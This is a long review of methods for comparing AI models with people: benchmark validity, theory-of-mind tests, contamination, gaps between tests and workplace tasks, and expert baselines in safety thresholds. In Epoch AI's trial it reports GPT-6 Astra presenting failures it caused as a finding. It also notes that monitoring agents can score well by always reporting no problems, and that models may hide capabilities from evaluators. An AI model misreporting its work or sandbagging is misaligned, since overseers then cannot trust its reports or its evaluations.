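But this general factor may have a different cause from the one in people. The ECI compares small models from 2023 with very large ones from 2026, and the later models had more computing power and more training on nearly everything. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but among pupils of the same age, shoe size is a poor predictor of vocabulary. Similarly, two abilities can rise together across three years of models without one predicting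 the other in any particular model.

Using a separate scale for each ability avoids part of this problem. The ADeLe researchers chose their abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, so a model can be high on one and low on another. They assume that people, animals and machines share these abilities to different degrees. Romero and colleagues found evidence for a related assumption, that similar things are hard for people and models. On additions and anagrams, models failed more often on the versions that people found harder. Early results on ARC-AGI-2 show that this agreement has limits.

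The relationships between abilities can also change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models scored lower in mathematics than their general score, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of theirs. The pattern in people is stable enough for psychologists to reuse a test for years, but a developer can change a model's pattern with one round of training, so researchers have to check it again for every new model.

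## Does an equal score mean an equal ability?

A common scale converts scores into estimates of ability, so any mistake about what the scores mean also affects the estimates. A person and a model can get the same score in different ways, or get different scores even though both have the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that linguists use for people. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" know the past tense of "swim" but have made a slip.

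Psychologists need to distinguish ability from performance when they study babies and animals, who cannot explain themselves. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness hid what they knew. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case chimpanzees could learn a language but not pronounce it. Nim learned words and short phrases but never the grammar, probably because he lacked the ability.

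Firestone's machine examples come from image recognition. Classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance, so the labels were weaker evidence than they seemed that classifiers see nothing like people do. In another experiment, nine classifiers stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and no handicap like the fixed list explained the failure. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same handicaps, or a version of the task that suits each, and drawing conclusions from the gap that remains.

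High scores need the same scrutiny, because a model may pass a test in a way people can't, such as by recalling thousands of published answers.

### Similar effects, different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on text versions of 13 laboratory tasks from psychology. It compared their results with those of the people in the original studies.

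In one task, called 2-back, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. In the sequence G, V, G, the last letter is a match. In G, V, V, the last letter is a lure, because it repeats a recent letter from the wrong place. People and models both accept lures more often than ordinary non-matching letters. A researcher who looked only at the direction of this effect might conclude that the models behave like people. The rates are very different:

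| | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: ordinary letters wrongly accepted | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Naming a colour when the written word agrees | 97.6% correct | 92.6% correct |
| Naming a colour when the written word conflicts | 92.5% correct | 55.5% correct |
| Repeating nine digits forwards | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct |

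The earlier letters stayed visible to the models, so forgetting cannot explain their 2-back errors. Some models may have misunderstood the task, which would be a failure of performance in Firestone's sense. The format also mattered, because most of the models had to answer at once and only the three that reasoned first were better than people at telling matches from lures. Among the models that answered at once, size did not help, and the nine largest accepted ordinary letters even more often than the average model did.

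Hou and colleagues also measured whether test-takers were more confident when they were right. They calculated the probability that a test-taker was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% if confidence is uninformative. People scored 71% on general-knowledge questions, and models only 57%. But a model also assigns a probability to each possible answer before it replies. In the 41 models with enough usable data, those probabilities scored 76%, slightly better than people, so they contained information that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

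In another task, participants could place a low or high bet on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, always bet low, although it got 86.7% of the answers right. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so the bets of those 30 models mostly depended on the label.

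No people took the text versions, so the conversion may have caused some of the differences. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are much stronger and may not make these errors.

### Scores that reflect the labels

Differences between a model's errors and people's are easy to miss when the model scores higher. In *HUME*, models scored outside the human range on 14 of 26 tasks, and people did better on some of those. For example, people scored 67.5 at judging whether Arabic sentences have similar meanings, while the best model scored 40.9. Other tasks show how a model can outscore people by matching doubtful labels.

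One task was to group scientific papers by subject. Two annotators' groupings agreed no more than expected by chance, and their average score was 49.2, against 84.6 for the best model. The official answers came from the categories used by arXiv, the online research archive. A paper about learning from sound and video could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio. A model that has learned how papers are usually categorized on arXiv will choose the official category more often than a thoughtful reader, so its higher score does not show that it understands the papers better.

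Doubtful labels do not explain every lead that models have over people. Annotators largely agreed about which documents were relevant to a search, yet the best model scored 96.4 and they scored 87.2. The samples were small, with 20 to 50 items in most tasks and one or two annotators, who also co-wrote the study. The study's most useful suggestion is to publish how often people agree alongside the scores, since a model's lead means little where people hardly agree.

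### Do models understand false beliefs?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The usual test is a false-belief story. In one such story, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the right answer is that she will look for it where she left it.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind had emerged in the newer models without anyone aiming for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do.

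A newly worded story can still follow a familiar plot. In one type of story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who cannot see inside reads the label. The correct answer is that this person expects chocolate, but a model could also give that answer through a simple habit, such as repeating the label. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person were fooled.

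Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned this objection into a larger test. They noted that Kosinski's original set contained only false beliefs, so a model could pass by always naming whatever was not in the bag. They added stories with correct labels, which defeat that trick. They also wrote versions in which the bag is transparent or a trustworthy friend reveals the contents, which defeat the habit of repeating the label. Models did worse on the altered stories, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that they relied on shallow shortcuts. (Kosinski's final paper, in 2024, did require models to pass true-belief versions too.)

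Like the original claim, these criticisms need a human baseline. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Adults also fail some altered stories, so a model's mistake on one doesn't by itself show that it lacks something people have. A broad test may be more informative than a single type of story. In *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 outscored people on false-belief items but did worse than them across a wider range of social abilities (75.3% against 86.1%).

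Models that reason before answering have since become much more robust. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces 14 new altered items, two for each of seven kinds of change. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. But all the models failed both items of one kind, and only GPT-5 earned even partial credit on another. In one failed item, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Anyone who pictures the room would expect Adu to see the flower on returning. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

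In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the mechanism in two open-weight models. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and recorded how the answers changed. One group of heads tracked whether a belief had gone out of date, and another retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads were active when an old photograph showed a food truck on a street it had since left, and when a computer program kept a copy of a list after the original changed. A signal taken from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories.

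This makes it unlikely that a model is only reciting Sally's story, at least for the simple stories Sahin and colleagues used. It also suggests that the model solves them differently from people. Part of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, whereas Sahin and colleagues found no mechanism specific to beliefs, though one may exist. Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. The altered stories show which changes in a situation a model can handle, which is a more practical question.

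### Has the model seen the test?

Contamination means that test items or close copies of them are in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* warns that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. If a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has also memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark's items, it will score 20% + 0.6 × 80%, or 68%.

Researchers can detect this by writing new items of the same kind, on which the model should score about 60%. With 200 new items the margin of error is about 7 points, so they could only just detect the difference. The score could also be lower because the new items are harder. Giving both sets to people helps separate the two explanations, because people should also do worse on the new set if it is harder.

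Researchers can reword an item without changing the answer to see whether a model depends on the exact wording, or change a detail so that the answer changes, as with the transparent bag, to see whether it depends on a familiar pattern. Benchmark designers can also keep some items private or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers keep the benchmark out of training data and lets others check whether a model has seen it. *Measuring what Matters* notes that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, probably because of contamination.

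The measured effect is much larger for theory-of-mind stories. In 2025 Sclar and colleagues had a program generate new stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves objects. Sahin and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. But the program was designed to search for stories that models would get wrong. The 9% therefore shows that success on classic stories does not carry over to every new one, but it does not show how much of that success came from memory.

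### Unequal help

Even with unseen items, people and models may get different amounts of practice, examples, tools and retries. Someone who solves 40% of problems in one attempt would solve 92% if allowed five independent attempts at each and credited with any success. A scaffold can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 99.9% with another.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one change to the prompt. Participants played an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program played the employer, who chooses whether to inspect. Doing well requires anticipating the employer. Some models received an ordinary prompt. Others first had to predict the employer's choice, and their move then followed from that prediction.

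| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

The 67 human players did about as well as GPT-5. GPT-4.1 did far worse than the players with one prompt but matched them when told to predict first. The players were not given that instruction and had at most four seconds to choose, so they might have improved with similar help.

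Gemini and DeepSeek both earned more with the prompt, but Gemini's predictions were worse than chance and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Their higher payoffs therefore do not prove that the prompt revealed a hidden understanding of the employer. The prompt may have raised payoffs by making the models vary their choices, since groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

Motivation is harder to equalise, because a model does not get bored over 150 rounds. The help each side gets should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about ordinary use, each side should have the help it would normally have. If it is about the best each side can do, the people should get coaching and strong incentives, and the model should get careful prompting.

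### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Even under fair conditions, equal scores indicate equal ability only if the test measures that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which it does. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. They found that 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

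The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will work with large numbers, which are harder for models. Most papers had one main reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, so the percentages are approximate.

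Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same one, and safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often agreed poorly.

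The agreement across capabilities, like the general factor behind the ECI, may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, and model size does not explain this as easily. A better BBQ accuracy score may therefore reflect better reasoning and be only weak evidence of less prejudice, yet developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

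### When does only the result matter?

Many users will not care how a model gets its answers. A computer-checked proof, for example, is correct however the model found it. Like Turing, de Haan and colleagues treat a model as having a skill if it acts as though it does. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also share their errors and uncertainty. They point out that copying human errors could be counterproductive in mathematics or protein structure prediction.

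The reply is right when someone can check each result, or when the test items are a fair sample of the work. A company that tests a model on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices can expect similar accuracy on next month's invoices if they are of the same kind, however the model produces its answers.

Inferring equal ability from an equal score is wrong when the conclusion goes beyond what the test covered. Most people would expect a person who understands the popcorn story to also understand a version with a transparent bag, but that expectation was unsafe for GPT-3.5. Errors and confidence also matter when people work with a model. If a clinic accepts a model's high-confidence decisions and sends the remaining cases to a doctor, it will send the wrong cases when the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Human-like behaviour matters most when a model stands in for people, for example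 in a simulated survey, or when a question has no correct answer apart from people's judgements.

Different errors can also be an advantage. Suppose a doctor and a model each misread 10 scans in 100. If they misread the same 10 in the same way, the model's second opinion won't reveal any of the doctor's errors. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 1 scan, and they will disagree on about 18, which another doctor can review.

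## Do results on tests carry over to real work?

Few benchmarks sample real work, as a company does when it tests a model on its own invoices. Their designers pick self-contained tasks that a program or an outside grader can mark, and usually nobody needs the finished work. In 2026, AI companies began publishing how well their agents do on tasks that staff wanted done, and Epoch AI tried models on its own office work.

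### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Coding agents now do part of the daily work of the researchers who build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study from November, estimates how often the agents succeed without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated human time for the task | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
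|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human times are estimates, whereas many of METR's come from timing people. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out can change the result a lot. If agents clearly succeed on 40 tasks in 100 and clearly fail on 30, with the other 30 uncertain, the published rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they may not share this problem.

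The figures also lack a human baseline. Some requests were probably vague or impossible, and a colleague would have failed at some of them too. Counting only unassisted successes also leaves out a lot of useful work. In the six months before the September post, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band.

From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Programs can check at least some of that code automatically, so an automatic check doesn't guarantee that agents will do well. Monitoring may be easy to score well on, because an agent that always reports no problems will usually be right if most training runs are healthy.

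OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of clearly described tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improve. If 26% of the tasks delegated in March were clearly described, the overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers learned to delegate better and raised that share to 72% by October, the success rate would be 46%, exactly matching the reported rise. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and researchers had also begun to delegate more high-level and longer work, which would lower the rate. Still, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from better delegation.

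OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite these success rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

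### Epoch AI's own office work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held language models to the standards that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October trial, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

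Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have met the easier requirements first. Every output would have needed revision or been unusable if an employee had submitted it.

A model can improve a great deal before its work becomes acceptable without correction. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it will meet all ten 90% of the time. Work that needs correction can still save time, but somebody has to find the mistakes.

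Some of the mistakes were hard to spot from the finished report. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions. Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

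In November, Hong reported that none of six models met the standard for employees, although two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The trial used only eleven tasks, and not every employer shares Epoch AI's taste in charts. It was also stricter than ordinary employment, where a new employee would usually get comments on a first draft. The choice of tasks also affected the result, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, which is good evidence that some of its work has already moved to models. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unable to do its work.

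### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR found a similar gap in programming in 2025, when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but when people reviewed the work as a whole, none of it was ready to add to the project as submitted. Typical faults included missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain. The study was small and the model is long out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But any benchmark that scores code only by running it would still miss faults like these.

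In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included AI research tasks that automatic tests could not adequately score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Press accounts of this result differ, so the exact count may be wrong. The result would also be more informative if the same staff had scored evaluations designed by people, without knowing who designed them, because many of those turn out not to be useful either.

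In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the data set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had given to Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The right answers in such a task are raters' judgments of how good each argument is, so a low score may show poor reasoning, or only that the model's standards differ from the raters'.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited this claim to "verifiable tasks", whose results can be checked reliably. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

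### Are real horizons many times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the size of the gap between tests and work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's time horizons. He then estimated horizons from OpenAI's internal data and from comparable figures in Google's model card (the document that describes a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon.

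At 80% success, the test-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the internal horizons with the 26.7 hours he expected for the leading models on 1 September, and got ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as typical task lengths for the two bands, METR's curve gives an internal 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12. The 80% figure is less reliable because it is far below the shortest task in either band.

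The test-based side of the comparison can also be checked. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 and, in METR's first estimate, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's ECI was 169 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points, a 19-point gain multiplies it by about 14, to 5.8 hours. That is more than 21 times the internal figure of 16 minutes. At 50% success, the ratio is 14 to 22, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 is used. Naam's lower ratios are therefore about right for the data he had.

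One of Naam's three objections is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure to convert. Any conversion is unreliable now, since METR warned in May that it could not accurately measure horizons above 16 hours. But for the conversion alone to explain a 21-fold gap, GPT-6 Astra's ECI would have to be about 22 points too high. The model would then do worse than GPT-5 on METR's tasks, which is implausible.

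Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models from any developer, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the horizon expected of OpenAI's own models. A large lead isn't apparent in public models either, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same ECI in October.

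Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but the evidence is hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks. This is also a test result, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

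Such a speed-up can be consistent with an 80% horizon of a few minutes, because researchers can run several agents at once, correct them as they work and discard the failures, while the horizon measures only what an agent finishes alone. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's. Naam reasonably criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

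The objection about impossible tasks does more damage. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but nobody checks a researcher's requests in advance. An experiment may depend on a file that no longer exists, or a researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware does not allow. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures lengthens the horizons considerably:

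| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 15% | 3 h 32 min | 34 min |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 18 min |

If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the 21-fold gap at 80% success shrinks to about 10-fold. If 30% are impossible, it shrinks to between 4-fold and 5-fold. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks.

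The two sides may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas an estimate for a task at OpenAI may be based on a researcher who already knows the code. If such a researcher works twice as fast as a newcomer, a one-hour task at OpenAI would count as two hours in METR's tests. Together with a 15% share of impossible tasks, this would reduce the gap to about fivefold. Both the twofold speed difference and the 15% share are guesses, but modest ones.

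Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he examined. OpenAI's figures for March and October fit this at 80% success but not at 50%. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months. That is only a little slower than the trend on METR's tests, though changes in delegation may account for some of the rise. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but barely more reliable on short ones.

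There is a real gap, probably severalfold and possibly more than tenfold, between the tasks that models finish in tests and those they finish alone at work. The ratios above 100 should not be used because they compare different companies' models. The gap keeps widening only for people who need high reliability, including many employers.

### Why does real work go worse?

Much of what people need to know at work isn't in any written instructions. An engineer at the online shop knows from a failure last spring that the payment program must keep working with an old accounting system. A fair benchmark task has to either state such facts or not depend on them. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the researchers removed such details from the prompts. Epoch AI's trial suggests that giving a model files does not solve the problem by itself, because Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still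 did not follow it.

Real requests also leave the goal partly unstated. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data. In one example, a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of her gain, which requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a delayed sale could cost her the whole tax break. The answer would get full marks in an exam, but a tax adviser would be expected to raise the deadline, because Anna did not know to ask about it.

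Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Slow feedback limits how many attempts can be scored. If a program's tests take a minute, a single computer can score 1,440 attempts a day, but if a research direction takes three months to judge, it can score only four a year. Newsroom America reports this as one reason models have improved faster at coding and mathematics than at judgment.

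Benchmark designers prefer tasks that can be scored quickly, for practical reasons. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. It would produce a gap between test results and real work even if every benchmark were free of errors and no model had seen the answers.

None of these studies separates the causes, because context, clarity and speed of feedback tend to go together. A trial could vary them one at a time, for example by giving models the same real task with and without the team's past messages. Meanwhile, an employer can give a model a sample of last month's requests, worded as staff first received them, and ask the people who needed the results whether they would have used the model's output. Hong and colleagues found that this took more work than running an ordinary benchmark.

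## How do developers and safety evaluators use comparisons with experts?

Developers have to judge before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They cannot test this on a real attempt, the way an employer can try a model on real requests and stop using it if the results are poor. They therefore run safer tests and compare the model's results with those of experts.

A company's safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold a review. Staff and outside evaluators then test whether a new model is near that level. If the model has crossed the threshold, or if nobody can show that it hasn't, the company adds the safeguards.

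### Human terms in company policies

Many thresholds describe a kind of worker or a person whom the model might help.

| Policy | Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research | The model can "fully automate entry-level AI research work" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research | The model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress |
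| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI research | The model is like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI research | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI |

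The March 2025 wording comes from Anthropic's policy history (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the current threshold.

None of these phrases specifies a test score. Two mid-career engineers can differ greatly, and a good assistant does many things that no benchmark covers, so each company has to choose tests to represent the phrase. The threshold for novices concerns uplift, the change in what people achieve with a model's help, but most tests measure the model alone. To connect the two, evaluators reason that a model that answers questions as well as a specialist would give a novice something like a specialist to consult.

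The safeguards also differ by threshold. GovAI, a governance research group, explains in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic commits to keep certain protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, limits on access, and security controls. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic makes a looser commitment to pursue the relevant goals on a public list.

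### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote them to cover practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab. The experts in the human baseline answered questions in their own specialties, could use the internet, and scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts in their own specialties.

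Giving virologists only the questions that fit their specialty makes this a fairer comparison than giving them all the whole test. The low scores partly reflect the marking, which gives credit only for selecting every true statement in a question and no false ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. They would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). At 85% per statement, they would get it right 44% of the time. So although o3 scored twice the experts' average, its advantage on each statement could be much smaller.

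The test has since shrunk to 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new language model in November. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text questions, so leaving out the image questions made little difference to the human average. But with only 107 questions, a model's score of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Beam's developers caution that their results do not apply to the full test.

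They also describe the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A related benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, but it also tests knowledge of methods and troubleshooting.

Turning a good answer into a result takes equipment, materials, manual skill and time to repeat what fails. A person also needs to know what to ask. In the test, a virologist has already decided which details of the experiment matter and put them in the question. A novice might leave out the detail that explains the failure, and the model would then give worse advice than its score suggests. Controlled trials of uplift can measure some of this, but a question test cannot.

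OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on the test in their 2025 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, as one part of a larger body of evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

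### Expert comparisons at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models had overtaken experts with PhDs on its biology and chemistry tests. On troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the best models did up to 90% better than the experts. That figure is relative to the experts' score, so it could mean that experts scored 30% and models 57%, or that experts scored 50% and models 95%. Readers need the actual scores to know how much room models have left to improve.

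In cybersecurity the Institute sorts tasks by the experience a person would need. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model to complete a task that would typically require more than ten years' experience. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of expert-level tasks. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

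The simulation had no defenders, so success does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. The difficulty labels are weaker evidence than human scores on the same tasks, because they depend on the designers' judgment. Even so, models went from completing none of the expert-level tasks to completing most of them in little over a year, and that rise is too large for mislabelled tasks to explain.

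### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Comparisons with experts are much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through it, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to do so.

In a made-up example, a safety team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model could guide a novice through dangerous work. Of the models that could, 95% would outscore experts on a question test. Of those that couldn't, 40% would too, because they know a lot. A score below the experts' would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 8%, but a score above theirs would raise it only to about 70%.

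Now suppose models improve until 90% of the harmless ones also beat the experts. The chance that a model with a high score is dangerous is then 51%, almost the same as before the test. A low score would still be reassuring, but hardly any model would get one. Rule-out tests are failing in this way because nearly every leading model now scores high on them, so they can rarely rule out danger.

A low score justifies clearing a model only if the dangerous work requires the tested ability and the evaluators got the model's best performance, which is hard if it refuses to answer or hides what it can do. The choice of experts also matters. A stronger human baseline makes a model easier to clear, whereas in most research it sets a more demanding standard. If average virologists score 22% and the best score 50%, a model that scores 40% is "below expert level" only when compared with the best. A cautious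 evaluator would therefore use the average, or an even lower figure.

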